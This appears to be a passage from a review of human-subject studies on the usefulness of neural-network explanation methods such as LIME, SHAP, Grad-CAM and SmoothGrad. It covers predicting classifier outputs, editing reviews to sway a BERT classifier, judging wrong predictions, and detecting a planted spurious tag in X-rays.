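The paper lists SHAP as model-agnostic, but the versions it tested use the network's gradients or a modified backward pass. On tweets, the model-agnostic explainers LIME and Anchors ranked first and last, with gradient-based SHAP between them. On photographs, LIME and Grad-CAM++, a later version of Grad-CAM, were too close to rank. The studies of speech and heartbeats included no model-agnostic explainer.

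Participants in this experiment didn't have to use the explanations, so their votes measure preference. Jeyakumar and colleagues mention that a map might highlight the sky behind an aeroplane when people expect it to highlight the aeroplane. If the network really relies on the sky, an engineer needs that map, but participants will probably vote for a different explanation. Similar training examples can win votes without showing what the network relied on. Three photographs of ships make "ship" seem a reasonable answer, whether the network used the hull or the water.

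*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) measured how participants rated explanations and how well they could use them to guess the detector's predictions. Participants rated LIME above IG on four of five criteria, all but satisfaction. However, those with IG did slightly better at guessing, by 2.9%, than those with LIME or GlobEnc, a method for transformers.

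All three methods raised accuracy by at least 12.9% over reading the text alone. But participants could see the highlights while they guessed, and highlights can reveal the answer. If a method colours evidence for "hateful" red, a reader can guess the detector's output by counting red words, without understanding anything about the detector.

### Predicting the network on new images

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, avoided this leak by removing the maps before the test. Each participant studied five images with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps, and did this three times. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, computed without the network. The researchers recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their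 checks, about 30 for each method and task.

There were three tasks:

- **Husky or wolf:** the network relied on the background, and half of its predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Leaves:** the network separated two plant families that a layperson can't tell apart by shape.
- **Foxes:** the network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when.

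The usefulness score is the accuracy of people who trained with maps divided by the accuracy of people who trained without them. If the first group gets 75% right and the second 60%, the score is 1.25. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements:

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
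| IG | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the first task, the group shown Grad-CAM maps averaged 82%, and the group shown no maps averaged 62%. This is good evidence that a map can teach people something about a network. The results with maps computed without the network show that just seeing a picture was not enough.

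Occlusion is the only model-agnostic explainer here, and it did about as well as SmoothGrad on the first task and slightly worse on the second. The resolution of the map seems to matter more than whether the method is gradient-based or model-agnostic. Grad-CAM and occlusion produce coarse patches, which suit large cues such as a snowy background. The three methods with significant gains on leaves all score single pixels, which suits fine details such as veins and leaf edges. However, the differences on leaves are small, and the experiment was not designed to test this idea.

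No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps showed people where to look but not what to look for. If a network separates two foxes by the shape of their ears, highlighting the ears in both pictures doesn't reveal which shape goes with which fox. They found support for this explanation: maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

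They also compared usefulness with deletion scores and found a weak, possibly negative, relationship. Some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful, which they call alarming. But deletion scores depend on the value used to replace deleted inputs and on how coarse the map is, so the result is evidence against using deletion scores to judge usefulness, and weaker evidence on whether faithfulness matters.

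### Changing a network's mind about a review

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest comparison of the two families on text. Its BERT-based classifier told real hotel reviews from fake ones with 89.8% accuracy, compared with about 60% for people. Participants guessed the classifier's prediction for a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence without changing what the review said about the hotel. During training, participants saw highlights from LIME or IG that updated as they typed, but they saw none during the test.

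Neither LIME nor IG clearly improved participants' guesses, and neither helped them lower the classifier's confidence more than a group that had trained without highlights did. Participants did pay attention to the highlights, since over 40% of all edits were to highlighted words.

Word weights from a linear model worked better. Arora and colleagues trained the model to imitate BERT and showed participants its weights, which are the same for every review. These participants became significantly better at manipulating BERT. The weights give readers an approximate general rule, whereas LIME and IG explain one review at a time, so readers have to work out the rule from a handful of cases.

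People have trouble remembering even such weights. In a parallel experiment with a linear classifier, participants who could see its weights reversed 36.7% of predictions, compared with 8.2% for those who couldn't. When the weights were no longer shown, the two groups reversed 16.0% and 15.0%, although the first group still lowered the classifier's confidence more (by 8.9 points against 5.9).

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

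People who work with a network often need to know when to overrule it. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help with this, using 950 crowd workers in 19 small studies. Grad-CAM was the only attribution method for ordinary networks, and the other three explanations came from networks designed to be interpretable. The studies therefore can't compare gradient-based attribution with model-agnostic explainers.

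In one task, participants saw a network's prediction of a bird's species with its Grad-CAM map and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong predictions. But the task had no group without maps, so some participants might have trusted the network anyway.

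A harder task showed four maps for the same bird, one for each of four possible species, with the names hidden. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time:

| Question | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Which species did the network choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network was wrong, participants could often use the attribution maps to tell which species it had chosen, but they were no better than chance at identifying the correct one.

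*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE gets unreliable answers because it asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales. The objection concerns a different type of explanation, which compares parts of an image with stored examples, and it is weaker when people only have to choose between four maps.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, had people classify photographs with a network's help. Attribution maps were no more effective than showing similar training images. On dog breeds, people who saw the maps did worse than the network alone. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, reviews evidence of this kind on LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP and concludes that using such methods may be worse than not using them. The husky experiment is evidence against such a general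 conclusion, but the warning is reasonable for people who would use a map to decide whether a single prediction is right.

### Faults that nobody has warned about

In the wolf and husky example, the network's reliance on snow is easy to recognise as a fault once a map highlights the snow. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when users don't know what to look for. They added a hospital's tag to all the pre-puberty hand X-rays in a training set. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays switched more than 85% of its predictions to pre-puberty, and as sound if it switched less than 10%.

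They then compared maps of tagged X-rays with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The SSIM was:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | IG | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it, but they also resemble the ideal map when the network ignores the tag, so an engineer could wrongly conclude that the network relies on it. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient's map was slightly closer to the ideal map when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it used the tag (0.71). Part of the similarity may come from large areas that are dark in both maps. None of the methods reliably showed when a network relied on a blurred background.

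A more basic problem is that a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the X-ray. A user who has never heard of the tag can discover it only if they happen to see a tagged X-ray.

In the accompanying experiment, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. Half of the conditions included a warning about possible misleading signals. Besides SmoothGrad, the experiment included TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and influence functions, which find the training images that most affected a prediction. The median ratings were:

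| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad lowered the faulty network's rating from 4 to 3, so people doubted the network but didn't reject it. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. The experiment didn't include LIME or SHAP. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view. It uses a score designed to compare explainers of every type, and argues that some may be able to detect unknown signals.

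When someone already suspects a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing attributions on inputs that contain it, for the class it is supposed to indicate. For the X-rays, that means choosing images with the tag and explaining the score for the pre-puberty group.
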